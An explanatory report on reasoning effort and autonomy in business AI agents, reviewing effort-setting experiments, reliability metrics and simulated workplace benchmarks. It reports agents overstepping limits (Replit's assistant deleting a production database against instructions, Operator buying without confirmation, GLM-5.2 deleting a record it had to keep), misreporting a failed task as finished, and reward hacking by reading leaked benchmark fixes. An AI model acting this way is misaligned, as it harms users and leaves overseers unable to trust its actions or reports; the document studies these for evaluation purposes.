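# Do reasoning models gain autonomy in business use, and how should that autonomy be measured?

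## Reasoning models, business agents and what autonomy means

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer or act. Businesses use them to write software, answer customers and handle documents, often inside agents, systems that let a model use tools in a loop to pursue a goal. Developers and buyers widely expect that a model that reasons more will need less human supervision. That expectation is hard to test, partly because people use "autonomy" to mean what a model can do, what a firm lets it do, or what it does in practice.

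Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for £4,200 of packaging. With a chatbot, an accounts clerk pastes the invoice into a chat window and asks whether the arithmetic is right. The model answers, and the clerk then finds the purchase order, enters the figures and schedules the payment. With a fixed workflow, the firm's engineers write software that sends each invoice to a model, which picks out the supplier, date and amount. Ordinary code then compares those figures with the purchase order, posts the invoice if they match and forwards it to a person if they don't. With an agent, the firm connects the model to the mailbox, the purchasing system and the ledger, and tells it to get correct invoices paid, without scripting the steps in advance. The agent opens the order, finds a price of £3,900, searches the mailbox, finds a message in which the buyer accepted a £300 surcharge, and posts the invoice.

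Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the same distinction in its guide *Building effective agents*. It defines a workflow as a system in which predefined code directs the model, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because they are predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. It also warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. On that advice, a workflow should handle the great majority of invoices, and only the awkward ones, such as the surcharge case, call for an agent.

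Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent". They quote OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". That definition assumes agents are autonomous before anyone has measured their autonomy. The simpler definition, a model using tools in a loop, leaves open how independent a given agent is.

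The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, permissions, memory and stopping rules, such as a maximum number of steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. A firm that installs a new model and connects it to the purchasing system in the same week therefore can't tell which change caused the result. The guide also distinguishes between what an agent reports and the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. For the invoice, the outcome is the entry in the ledger.

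### What reasoning and effort change

Developers usually train models to reason by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. The model reasons by generating extra tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. According to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, the model uses these tokens to break down the request and consider several approaches to it. It can generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, which customers pay for but cannot read. Models can also reason in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes Claude reflecting on the result of each tool call before it chooses the next step. For an agent, this may matter more than long reasoning at the start, because the email about the surcharge only turns up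 halfway through the task.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model offers all of them. OpenAI suggests "none" for voice and classification, "low" for customer support, "medium" for long delegated tasks, and "xhigh", one step below "max", only where a firm's own tests show a clear benefit. Anthropic has five levels, from "low" to "max".

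The effort setting affects every token the model produces, including its tool calls and its reply, according to Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of technical documentation. At lower levels Claude makes fewer tool calls and goes straight to action, while at higher levels it may make more calls and set out a plan first. Anthropic warns that in long agent tasks, low effort makes Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, more likely to skip a search, stop early or skip a check. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) adds that effort governs how much of a task the model does before it checks in with the user. Anthropic trained the model to behave differently at each level, so Claude tends to ask for missing context at low effort and to look for it itself at high effort.

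A low-effort agent might ask the clerk about the £300 difference, while a high-effort agent searches the mailbox. Both may pay the right amount, but the clerk does less work with the high-effort agent. Higher effort can therefore reduce human involvement without making the result more accurate, so fewer questions do not by themselves mean better work.

The effort setting is difficult to use in experiments. An improvement at high effort may come mostly from an extra search or check, and little from longer thinking. The labels also aren't comparable between models, because Anthropic recalibrated the levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and "medium" now produces a different amount of thinking than it did on Sonnet 5. Experimenters can't compare reasoning with no reasoning on some of the newest models, because GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none" and Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't allow users to switch thinking off.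 Finally, the setting guides the model but doesn't impose a fixed budget, so even at a low setting Claude still thinks about problems that are hard enough.

### Ability, permission and practice

Writers on robotics and automation had divided autonomy into separate properties well before language models. The first myth in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) is that autonomy is a single property. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's capacity to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control.

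For business agents, self-sufficiency is roughly the ability to work unaided, meaning how much of a task an agent can complete correctly without human help. Self-directedness is close to granted autonomy, which is what a firm permits an agent to do without approval. Exercised autonomy is how independently the agent works in actual use, given its own pauses and people's interventions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that exercised autonomy depends on the model, the user and the product together.

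Any one of these can be high while the other two are low. Ability exceeds the other two when a firm tightly controls a strong agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Their example is an agent that does well on benchmarks but must consult its user before each action. An accounts department might run its invoice agent this way for years, whatever the model's scores.

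An agent's permission exceeds its ability when a firm connects a weak model to its bank account and switches approvals off. The agent needs no approval to act, but it can't match invoices to orders, so it stops at most invoices to ask a question. Strong agents also stop on their own. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

An agent has more autonomy in practice than it should when it acts without permission and gets the job wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two such incidents. The AI assistant of Replit, a software company, deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both incidents would count as highly autonomous in a log that recorded only the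 absence of human intervention.

### Automation without autonomy

Automation means having a machine do a task, whether or not the machine makes any decisions. Frizell (2024), in a paper for the Royal Institution of Naval Architects, uses the term for a machine that carries out a defined process as programmed and normally needs no human intervention. For example, a model might sort a million emails a month by a fixed rule that sends messages with an invoice number to accounts and everything else to the general inbox. This process is fully automated because no person is involved, but the model decides almost nothing. An agent that spends an hour on one disputed invoice and asks the clerk two questions is less automated but makes far more decisions.

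Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a recurring study of how people use Claude, measures automation separately from the autonomy that users give Claude. Most use by customers who call the model from their own software is automated. In that traffic, the share of office and administrative work, such as managing email and processing documents, rose by three percentage points between August and November 2025, to 13%. This growth is decent evidence that firms are handing over routine tasks, but weak evidence about how much the model decides.

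Feng and colleagues would classify the email sorter differently. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. A calculator that runs unsupervised in the background therefore has high autonomy but low "agency", which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. Their definition is coherent and suits their purpose of grading agents by the role left to the user, but it is less useful for the question about reasoning. When a fixed rule leaves nothing to decide, more reasoning can improve almost nothing, and the firm could have removed the human years ago with ordinary software.

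### From more reasoning to less supervision

The claim that reasoning makes business agents more independent depends on four others: more reasoning produces more correct work, more correct work is more consistent, firms grant wider permission to agents whose work is consistent, and wider permission reduces the time people spend on the task. Any of these could be false, and testing them requires different kinds of evidence.

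Experiments that fix the model and the harness and vary only the effort setting are the most direct test of whether reasoning makes work more correct. Measurements of time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, are less direct evidence because successive models differ in much besides reasoning. Even vendors' advice gives some reason for caution about higher effort settings. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 that "high" already provides most of the gain in capability, that gains above it are uneven, and that "max" often adds little. It warned users of the older Claude Opus 4.7 that "max" could cause overthinking on some tasks with structured output, a category that includes copying an invoice into fixed fields.

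Repeated runs are needed to test whether an agent is consistently correct, and three measures describe the results. Pass@1 is the share of tasks the agent solves on a single run. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k runs, which suits work where a person or a test can pick out the good attempt. Pass^k is the share it solves on all k runs, and *τ-bench* (2024), a simulated customer-service test, introduced it for work where every attempt needs to succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of handling an invoice correctly and the runs are independent, it has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs.

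The usual way to estimate these figures is to run each task n times, count the c successes, and average over tasks:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If an agent succeeds on four of five runs, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, but on average cubing overstates consistency.

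The 73% also assumes that every task has the same 90% chance. Agents with the same average can behave very differently:

| How the 90% average arises | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every invoice has a 90% chance | 90% | 99.9% | 73% |
| Half have a 100% chance, half 80% | 90% | 99.6% | 76% |
| Nine in ten always succeed, one in ten always fails | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An accounts department would probably prefer the agent in the bottom row. If the invoices it always gets wrong are the ones in foreign currencies, the firm can send those to a person and leave the agent alone with the rest. When failures strike at random, there is no such group to set aside. (These figures concern repeats of the same task. For three different invoices drawn at random, the chance that all three come out right is 73% in every row.)

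Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks. Their measure of overall reliability combined consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well the agent's stated confidence matched its results. Reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but by less than their lead in accuracy would suggest. The study covers two benchmarks with one harness each and doesn't include the GPT-6 and Claude 5 generations, so the size of the gap may have changed. It is still good evidence that a firm can't infer an agent's consistency from its accuracy score.

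Researchers can use company records, surveys and interviews to test whether agents that work consistently are given wider permission. A firm may withhold it because a single mistake would be expensive, or because the agent isn't consistent enough for the role. Rabanser and colleagues note that a 90% success rate may be good enough for an assistant but not for a system that works autonomously, if nobody can predict which tasks will go wrong. Permission can also widen for reasons largely unrelated to the agent's work. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the growth in automatic approval among its long-standing users may reflect people changing that default to suit their preferences.

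Usage logs and company records are evidence about the last step, from wider permission to less human involvement. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let more actions run without approval but also interrupted the agent more often. This looks like a change in how people supervise as much as a reduction in supervision. Some of the supervision may also move outside what a vendor's logs record. For example, an accounts team that stops approving each invoice and instead audits a sample every Friday has given its agent wider permission, but only comparing staff hours before and after would show whether the change saved any labour.

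## Experiments that change only the reasoning setting

The cleanest test of what reasoning adds is to run one model on the same tasks in the same harness at several effort settings, because any difference beyond chance then comes from the setting. Comparing a new reasoning model with an old model makes the effect of reasoning harder to isolate, because the two usually also differ in training data, size and practice with tools.

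The harness alone can change a score substantially. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs that uses hidden tests to check each fix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 52.8% of the bugs in a minimal harness and 63.2% in one with more tools.

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025), an early study of reasoning agents, shows how comparisons between models can mislead by making reasoning look like a handicap for agents. The researchers tested 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and had another model score each run from 0 to 10 for overthinking, which means relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be acting and reading the results. For example, an agent might write long plans that it never carries out, or stop because it predicts a failure without testing for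 it. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. But when the researchers varied only the effort setting of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, it overthought less at high effort (2.4) than at low effort (2.8) and fixed more bugs (29.1% against 21.0%). Something else about the reasoning models, perhaps their training, probably explains their higher average. Letting o1 call tools in its native format, with effort still at high, raised the share of bugs it fixed to 47.7%, more than twice the gain from raising effort.

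More effort fairly reliably helps with questions that a model answers in a single reply. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) cites DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1-Flash model, whose average over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when effort was raised from 25 to 100. The model used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. The improvement may not justify the extra cost. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort and with the effort setting omitted, on 30 competition maths problems. Each correct answer cost 8.7 cents at high effort and 7.7 cents without the setting.

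### Tasks gained and lost

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, at up to five effort settings each, on four benchmarks. AIME 2026 (30 competition maths problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) need only a single reply per question. Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (a sample of 44 tasks that involve changing large software projects) need an agent. For each model and benchmark, the researchers kept the tasks, prompts and harness fixed.

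Reasoning made an enormous difference to the maths. GPT-5.6-terra got 7% of its AIME attempts right with reasoning off and 97% at extra-high. On Terminal-Bench the same model went from 61% to 74%. An agent can probably make up for some missing reasoning by trying things and reading the results. The share of Terminal-Bench tasks that each model solved was:

| Model | Off | Low | Medium | High | Top setting |
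|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39% | 49% | 53% | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 61% | 65% | 69% | 74% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66% | 76% | 76% | 85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 57% | 64% | 71% | 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | – | – | 72% | 72% |
| Inkling | 43% | 31% | 29% | 36% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 78% | – | 81% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65% | 56% | – | 64% | 70% |

The top setting is extra-high for the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5, and max for the other four, which are open-weight models that anyone can download. Each figure could be off by up to about ten points. Of the seven models with a low setting, six solved more tasks at the top setting than at low, and Kimi K3 solved fewer. The steps in between are uneven. Claude Sonnet 5 solved as many tasks with reasoning off as at extra-high.

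The totals also don't show which tasks changed. At the extra-high setting, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks it had failed at high but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. Even when a model's total rises, it can fail tasks it solved at a lower setting. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

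These reversals don't establish that extra reasoning makes agents worse. To save money, the researchers ran each agent task only once per setting. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task at either setting, it has a 25% chance of passing at the lower setting and failing at the higher one. Twenty such tasks would produce about five losses and five gains even if the setting had no effect. If the high and extra-high settings were equally good for GPT-5.6-sol, 13 changed results would split at least as unevenly as eight to five about 58% of the time.

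Sun and colleagues also analysed DeepSWE, another software benchmark, which has four runs per task at each setting. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 of its 113 tasks at least once at high effort and 85 at extra-high, gaining seven and losing 12. The researchers conclude that reversals persist with repeated runs at rates comparable to chance, and they don't claim that the chance of success fell on any task. The reversals are better evidence that agents are inconsistent than that more reasoning hurts them. An accounts department usually gets one run per invoice, so it can't assume that a higher setting will preserve every earlier success and would have to test the agent again.

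### What the extra effort costs

To separate cost from success, the same researchers looked at the tasks that a model solved at every setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on these tasks, but most increases were far smaller. On Terminal-Bench, the extra-high setting cost 2.5 times as much as the low setting for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.0 times as much for Claude Sonnet 5.

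Longer runs account for much of the increase in cost. At each step, the harness sends the model the whole history of the run, and the customer pays for that input again. If every step adds a similar amount of text, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total input text. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average run grew from 14.7 model calls at the low reasoning setting to 28.4 at extra-high, and the charge for input text rose about 3.5 times, from $0.17 to $0.60 per task. The total cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

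Switching reasoning off can also cost more, for the same reason. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Kimi K3, chosen because its full reasoning is visible. Moving from no reasoning to low effort saved 1.48 million tokens and slightly improved the results. With reasoning off, the model wrote about 12 times as much in its replies and tool calls on two of the benchmarks, and more of its interpretation of tool results appeared in that text. Switching reasoning off therefore moves some of it into the visible text instead of removing it all, so comparing "off" with low effort may understate what reasoning contributes.

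Zeng and colleagues also ran a more direct test. At each step they deleted Kimi K3's reasoning before the model chose its reply and next action. The share of tasks it solved fell from 89% to 73% on the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and from 65% to 56% on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of work with many unfamiliar tools. Restatements and padding made up 41% of the reasoning on SWE-bench Verified and 46% on MCP-Atlas. When they deleted only these, the SWE-bench Verified score stayed about the same and the MCP-Atlas score fell by less than three points. This is good evidence that the reasoning helps, and that the model could do nearly as well with much less of it.

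Sun and colleagues also counted the cost of the user's waiting time. They added w × N / (3600 × r) to each bill, where N is the number of tokens the model generates, r is its speed in tokens per second and w is the average US hourly wage, $33.54. This raises the cost of the $1.24 task to $4.62, assuming the user does nothing else while waiting. An agent that works unattended removes most of the waiting cost, so a firm that has already delegated the work can afford higher effort than one whose staff watch the agent.

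### What agents do with the extra effort

Across the benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues used, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, but didn't measurably improve from high to max. Of the additional tokens used at max, 81% went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same, and only 12% went to tasks that failed at high but succeeded at max.

The researchers sorted the agent's reasoning and its visible actions into eight kinds of work. As reasoning effort rose, Kimi K3 tended to spend less of its reasoning on drawing conclusions from information it already had, and more on retrieving information, interpreting it, checking results and recovering from errors. Checking increased most in software work, and retrieval increased most in customer service. The mix of visible actions changed much less. In customer service, the agent took about as many steps at every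 setting but reasoned more between them at higher effort. In software work, it took more steps as effort rose.

More checking doesn't always change the result. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, Sun and colleagues counted an average of 6.6 checks per run at the lowest and 12.3 at the highest. An agent can also check the wrong thing. In one task, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's test rejected the output, although the low-effort run had passed. This is a silent failure, in which the agent reports a task as finished but the result is wrong. In another task, GLM-5.2 at max effort did more checking than at its lower setting but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve.

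### Recovering from failure

Some of the largest gains from more reasoning effort appear when the environment changes partway through the work. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents five tasks in a row and 28 simulated software tools with meaningless names such as fn_d588. Agents had to try the tools to learn what they did. One version of the benchmark also reshuffles the names of seven tools between tasks, much as an update to a purchasing system might move its functions around. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all five tasks in 10% of its 20 attempts at low effort and 90% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 60% to 100%.

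At low effort, Gemini stopped early in all 18 of its failed attempts. In a business, a person would have had to finish the work, so this result is more relevant to supervision than a maths score is.

The agents still didn't find the efficient way to recover. Suppose the tool name that used to read files now lists users. The agent can look up which name used to list users, try that one, and repeat this until it reaches the file reader. Each reshuffle moves seven names around a single loop, so this takes at most six extra calls. A task needs four tools, and the chance that a reshuffle has moved at least one of them is 1 − C(21, 4) / C(28, 4), or about 71%. The method should therefore take about 4.25 extra calls per task on average. Claude Sonnet 5 made 8.9 times that many at low effort and 7.5 times that many at high effort. At both settings, it tried the right next name within three actions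 about 14% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from random choice.

More reasoning made Claude Sonnet 5 more efficient in tests by Toh and colleagues, although their abstract says that it only amplifies brute-force search. At high effort, the model made about 20% fewer calls to tools it had already explored, and it never ran out of its allowance of 100 actions per task, which had ended eight of its attempts at low effort. But higher effort could not make up for every difficulty. When the benchmark combined the reshuffles with random timeouts and tight step limits, Claude Sonnet 5 completed none of its 20 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed four.

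### Leaked answers

Part of the apparent gain from higher reasoning effort on SWE-Bench Pro came from agents finding the existing fix. The tasks ask for changes that programmers have since made to real projects, and the original test environment could expose a project's later history, including the fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort.

Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6-sol's solve rate at extra-high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and all eight models did worse at their highest setting. Averaged over the seven models with a low setting, the gain from low to the highest setting shrank from 29 points to 11. GPT-5.6-sol no longer gained anything, solving 59.1% at both low and extra-high. These are rough figures from 44 tasks. They may understate the true gain, because the benchmark counts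 any run costing more than $5 as a failure, which penalises high effort, and because blocking the internet may have removed some legitimate help along with the answers.

The correction follows Jain's audit for Cursor, a company that makes coding agents, published as *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain used an AI auditor to read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort on SWE-Bench Pro, and found that in 63% of the successful runs the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Jain also gives scores by effort level for a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. Moving from low to max effort raised Opus 4.8's score by 11.7 points in the ordinary environment and by 7.7 in the sealed one. This suggests that about a third of the gain in the ordinary environment came from leaks and the rest was real.

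Outside a benchmark, firms often want an agent to look up an existing answer, and the invoice agent did well to find the email about the surcharge. But when an agent scores well on a software repair benchmark by retrieving existing fixes, the score can lead a firm to overestimate how well the agent will repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

SWE-Bench Pro has other faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories. Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE probably deserve more weight as evidence about effort.

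### Starting low and escalating

Most tasks don't need high effort but some do, so a firm would like to choose the setting for each task. But when Sun and colleagues asked models to pick a setting from the task description, the results were not consistently better than picking at random.

Their alternative is to run every task at the lowest setting, check the result, and retry at the highest setting only if the check fails. They used their existing runs to calculate how this policy would have performed. It matched or beat always using the highest setting for every model on every benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17%, and Kimi K3's rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its cost fell by 31%. But the policy raised costs for four of the eight models on that benchmark, including an 88% increase for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

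Some of that improvement comes simply from having a second attempt. To allow for this, the researchers used the repeated runs on DeepSWE to compare three ways of spending two attempts, with the second attempt only after a failure:

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra-high | Extra-high, then extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 3% ($0.03) | 57% ($0.31) | 71% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 35% ($0.61) | 65% ($1.69) | 72% ($2.38) |
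| GPT-5.6-sol | 60% ($1.69) | 77% ($3.80) | 80% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44% ($3.81) | 59% ($10.99) | 64% ($17.61) |

The percentages are the share of tasks solved, and the dollar figures are the average cost per task. A second attempt at extra-high helps much more than a second attempt at low, which is some of the best evidence that effort helps agents with long tasks. Two attempts at extra-high solve the most tasks, but for GPT-5.6-sol they add three percentage points and cost about 60% more.

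If a low-effort run costs L, a high-effort run costs H, and low effort succeeds with probability p, then trying low effort first and escalating only after a failure costs L + (1 − p) × H on average. This is less than the cost of always using high effort when L / H is less than p. For GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, L / H is about 0.4 and p is about 0.76, so escalation should save around 36%. The actual saving was about half that, probably because the tasks that fail at low effort also cost the most at high effort.

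All of this assumes that the check is reliable. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol gets about 76 of every 100 tasks right at low effort, and the retry fixes about 12 of the other 24. If the check catches only half of the wrong results, the retry fixes about six. Total success then drops to 82%, which is no better than running everything at extra-high effort, and the firm accepts 12 wrong results without a retry. If the check rejects good work, the firm pays for retries it didn't need.

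*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents can't yet reliably check their own work. The study tested ten models on a mix of search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by roughly half. But the agents often failed to pick out the correct attempt, whether they judged each one, compared them in pairs or took a majority vote. GPT-5, acting as an outside judge, generally did worse than the models judging their own work.

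Li and colleagues also made agents work longer, using a harness that prompted them to continue whenever they tried to finish. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and answers to individual tasks switched between right and wrong. This is weaker evidence about effort settings, because the harness forced the agents to continue when they would have stopped, and the models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among them) are now old.

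*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a trial of Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two software tasks. The scores were identical at every level because the tasks were too easy for extra effort to improve them, though on one task the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The model also failed the same items at every level, and when the researchers investigated, they found two faults in their checking program. For firms that rely on an automatic check, failures that don't change with effort are a useful warning that the check itself may be wrong.

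For most invoices, ordinary code can compare the amount with the purchase order, so escalation would be easy to set up. The £4,200 invoice would fail that check even after the agent handled it correctly, because the order was for £3,900. For a market analysis or a reply to an angry customer, the only check may be a person, whose time also costs money.

### Ability without permission

These experiments measure how well an agent can work unaided. The agents ran in test environments where their actions needed no approval and nobody could adjust their freedom based on their performance. Anthropic's documentation suggests that agents ask fewer questions at higher effort, but the coding benchmarks can't test this because the agents have nobody to ask. Most of the tasks involve software or puzzles, and effort may affect office work differently.

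## Experiments in simulated workplaces

Much office work is applying rules and dealing with other people, and software benchmarks barely test either. Three studies from 2026 varied reasoning effort on simulated business work, and their results appear to conflict on how much more effort helps.

### Routine office tasks

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, gave GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-sol 14 routine jobs, including coding invoices, processing refunds and reviewing access rights. Each job was a short queue of items. The prompt told the agent to complete 100% of the queue, but it also contained rules that made this impossible by requiring the agent to set one item aside. The agent had a tool that would complete this item, but the rules prohibited using it. In the invoice task, one of five invoices had no contract, so the agent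 had to suspend it. The force_code tool would have completed the invoice anyway, but the prompt reserved that tool for the accounts payable manager.

In some versions of the tasks, the agent could learn that using the forbidden tool would count towards its completion target. The researchers ran the agents 420 times each at low and max effort, and a program checked the final state of each run. The agents completed the work correctly at both levels and never used the forbidden tool. At low effort, they used about 43% fewer output tokens and took 20% less time than at max effort.

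Because every run at low effort succeeded, the experiment has a ceiling effect and could not have detected any improvement from max effort, only harm. The result is good evidence that these two models don't need high effort for short jobs with clear written rules, but it can't show whether more effort helps with harder office work.

The max setting produced very little extra reasoning, probably because the jobs required so little. The median run of GPT-5.6-terra used 72 reasoning tokens at low effort and 408 at max. Low effort saves less than 43% in money because most of the tokens in these runs were input, which fell by only 14% to 18%. A typical low-effort run used about 23,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. If an output token costs six times as much as an input token, low effort reduces the total cost by about a fifth.

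GPT-5.6-terra broke no rules in 84 runs at each effort level for each version of the tasks, but Xu and Wu calculate that its true rate of rule-breaking could be as high as 3.5%. That calculation treats the runs as independent, but they were six runs of each of 14 tasks. If rule-breaking depended entirely on the task, the repeats would add no information, and 14 tasks without a rule break would rule out only rates above about 19%.

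The study also provides little evidence on how low-effort agents respond to direct temptation. In most runs, the agent set the blocked item aside and learned only later, or never, that the forbidden tool would count. The agent received the message while the item was still open in only 30 runs, 28 of them at max effort.

### Data analysis in a simulated company

Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) set agents much harder work in *Argo-Bench*. They simulated a food delivery company in New York with 81 million orders in 2024, and exported its records to a database of 235 tables. The agent receives a request like one a manager might send, works out which tables matter, analyses them and files a decision. For example, the agent might ban a list of fraudulent accounts, forecast next month's courier pay or decide where to cut bonuses.

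The grading program has access to facts that the database leaves out, such as which couriers stole orders. This lets it score a list of bans by the fraud losses they prevent, minus the revenue lost from banning honest customers. Each of the 210 tasks has a maximum score of 100, and the researchers count a task as solved at 95 or above. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 14 models, with 34.8% of the tasks solved and an average score of 59.5, which leaves plenty of room for extra effort to improve results.

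The average scores at each effort setting were:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | – | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
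| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | – | – | 16.9 | 21.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 17.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.0 |

The GPT-6 and Claude models scored higher with each increase in effort. Opus 5.5 made most of its gain between low and medium effort, and Sonnet 5.5 made most of its gain above medium. Kimi K3 also improved steadily. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max improved from low to medium but not detectably after that. Muse Spark 1.3 hardly changed above medium, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved only at its top setting.

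Tomitsuka and colleagues suggest that long runs may cancel out the benefit of extra reasoning in some models. A model can hold only a limited amount of text, its context window, and longer reasoning fills the window sooner. Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models, accounted for all 65 runs that filled the window. The researchers suspect that other models lose track of the original request among the data returned by hundreds of tool calls. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 250 model calls per task, against 82 for Opus 5.5, and accounted for 43 of the 56 runs that reached the 500-turn limit.

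The explanation is plausible but untested. Qwen filled its context window in 65 runs, about a tenth of its total, and Muse reached the turn limit in 43, about a twentieth of its total. Every drop in score above medium effort was under two points, which the researchers treat as chance.

In one task, a marketing dashboard had to separate members of a loyalty scheme from non-members. A member whose card payment fails keeps the benefits for seven days and then loses them, but the contract remains on record for about two more weeks. Only Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol published the correct table, and only at extra-high effort. GPT-6.1 Sol first relied on the contract dates. It then checked its result against orders, found 1,057 from supposed members who had received no benefit, and started again. An employee might otherwise have had to find this mistake.

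More effort didn't always lead an agent to the right objective. In one task, the company wanted to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses, which it pays to avoid more expensive surge pay. At extra-high effort, GPT-6 Astra used a sophisticated analysis to measure how many hours of work each bonus bought. Its plan lost $86,281, whereas cutting every bonus by the same proportion would have saved about $400,000. Opus 5.5 noticed the link with surge pay and saved $3.09 million. When the prompt explained what the bonuses were for and pointed out that the company had randomly withheld some of them, the average score across all models and settings rose from 18.5 to 61.7. That gain was larger than any model got from more effort across the benchmark, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the gain from the prompt covers a single family of tasks.

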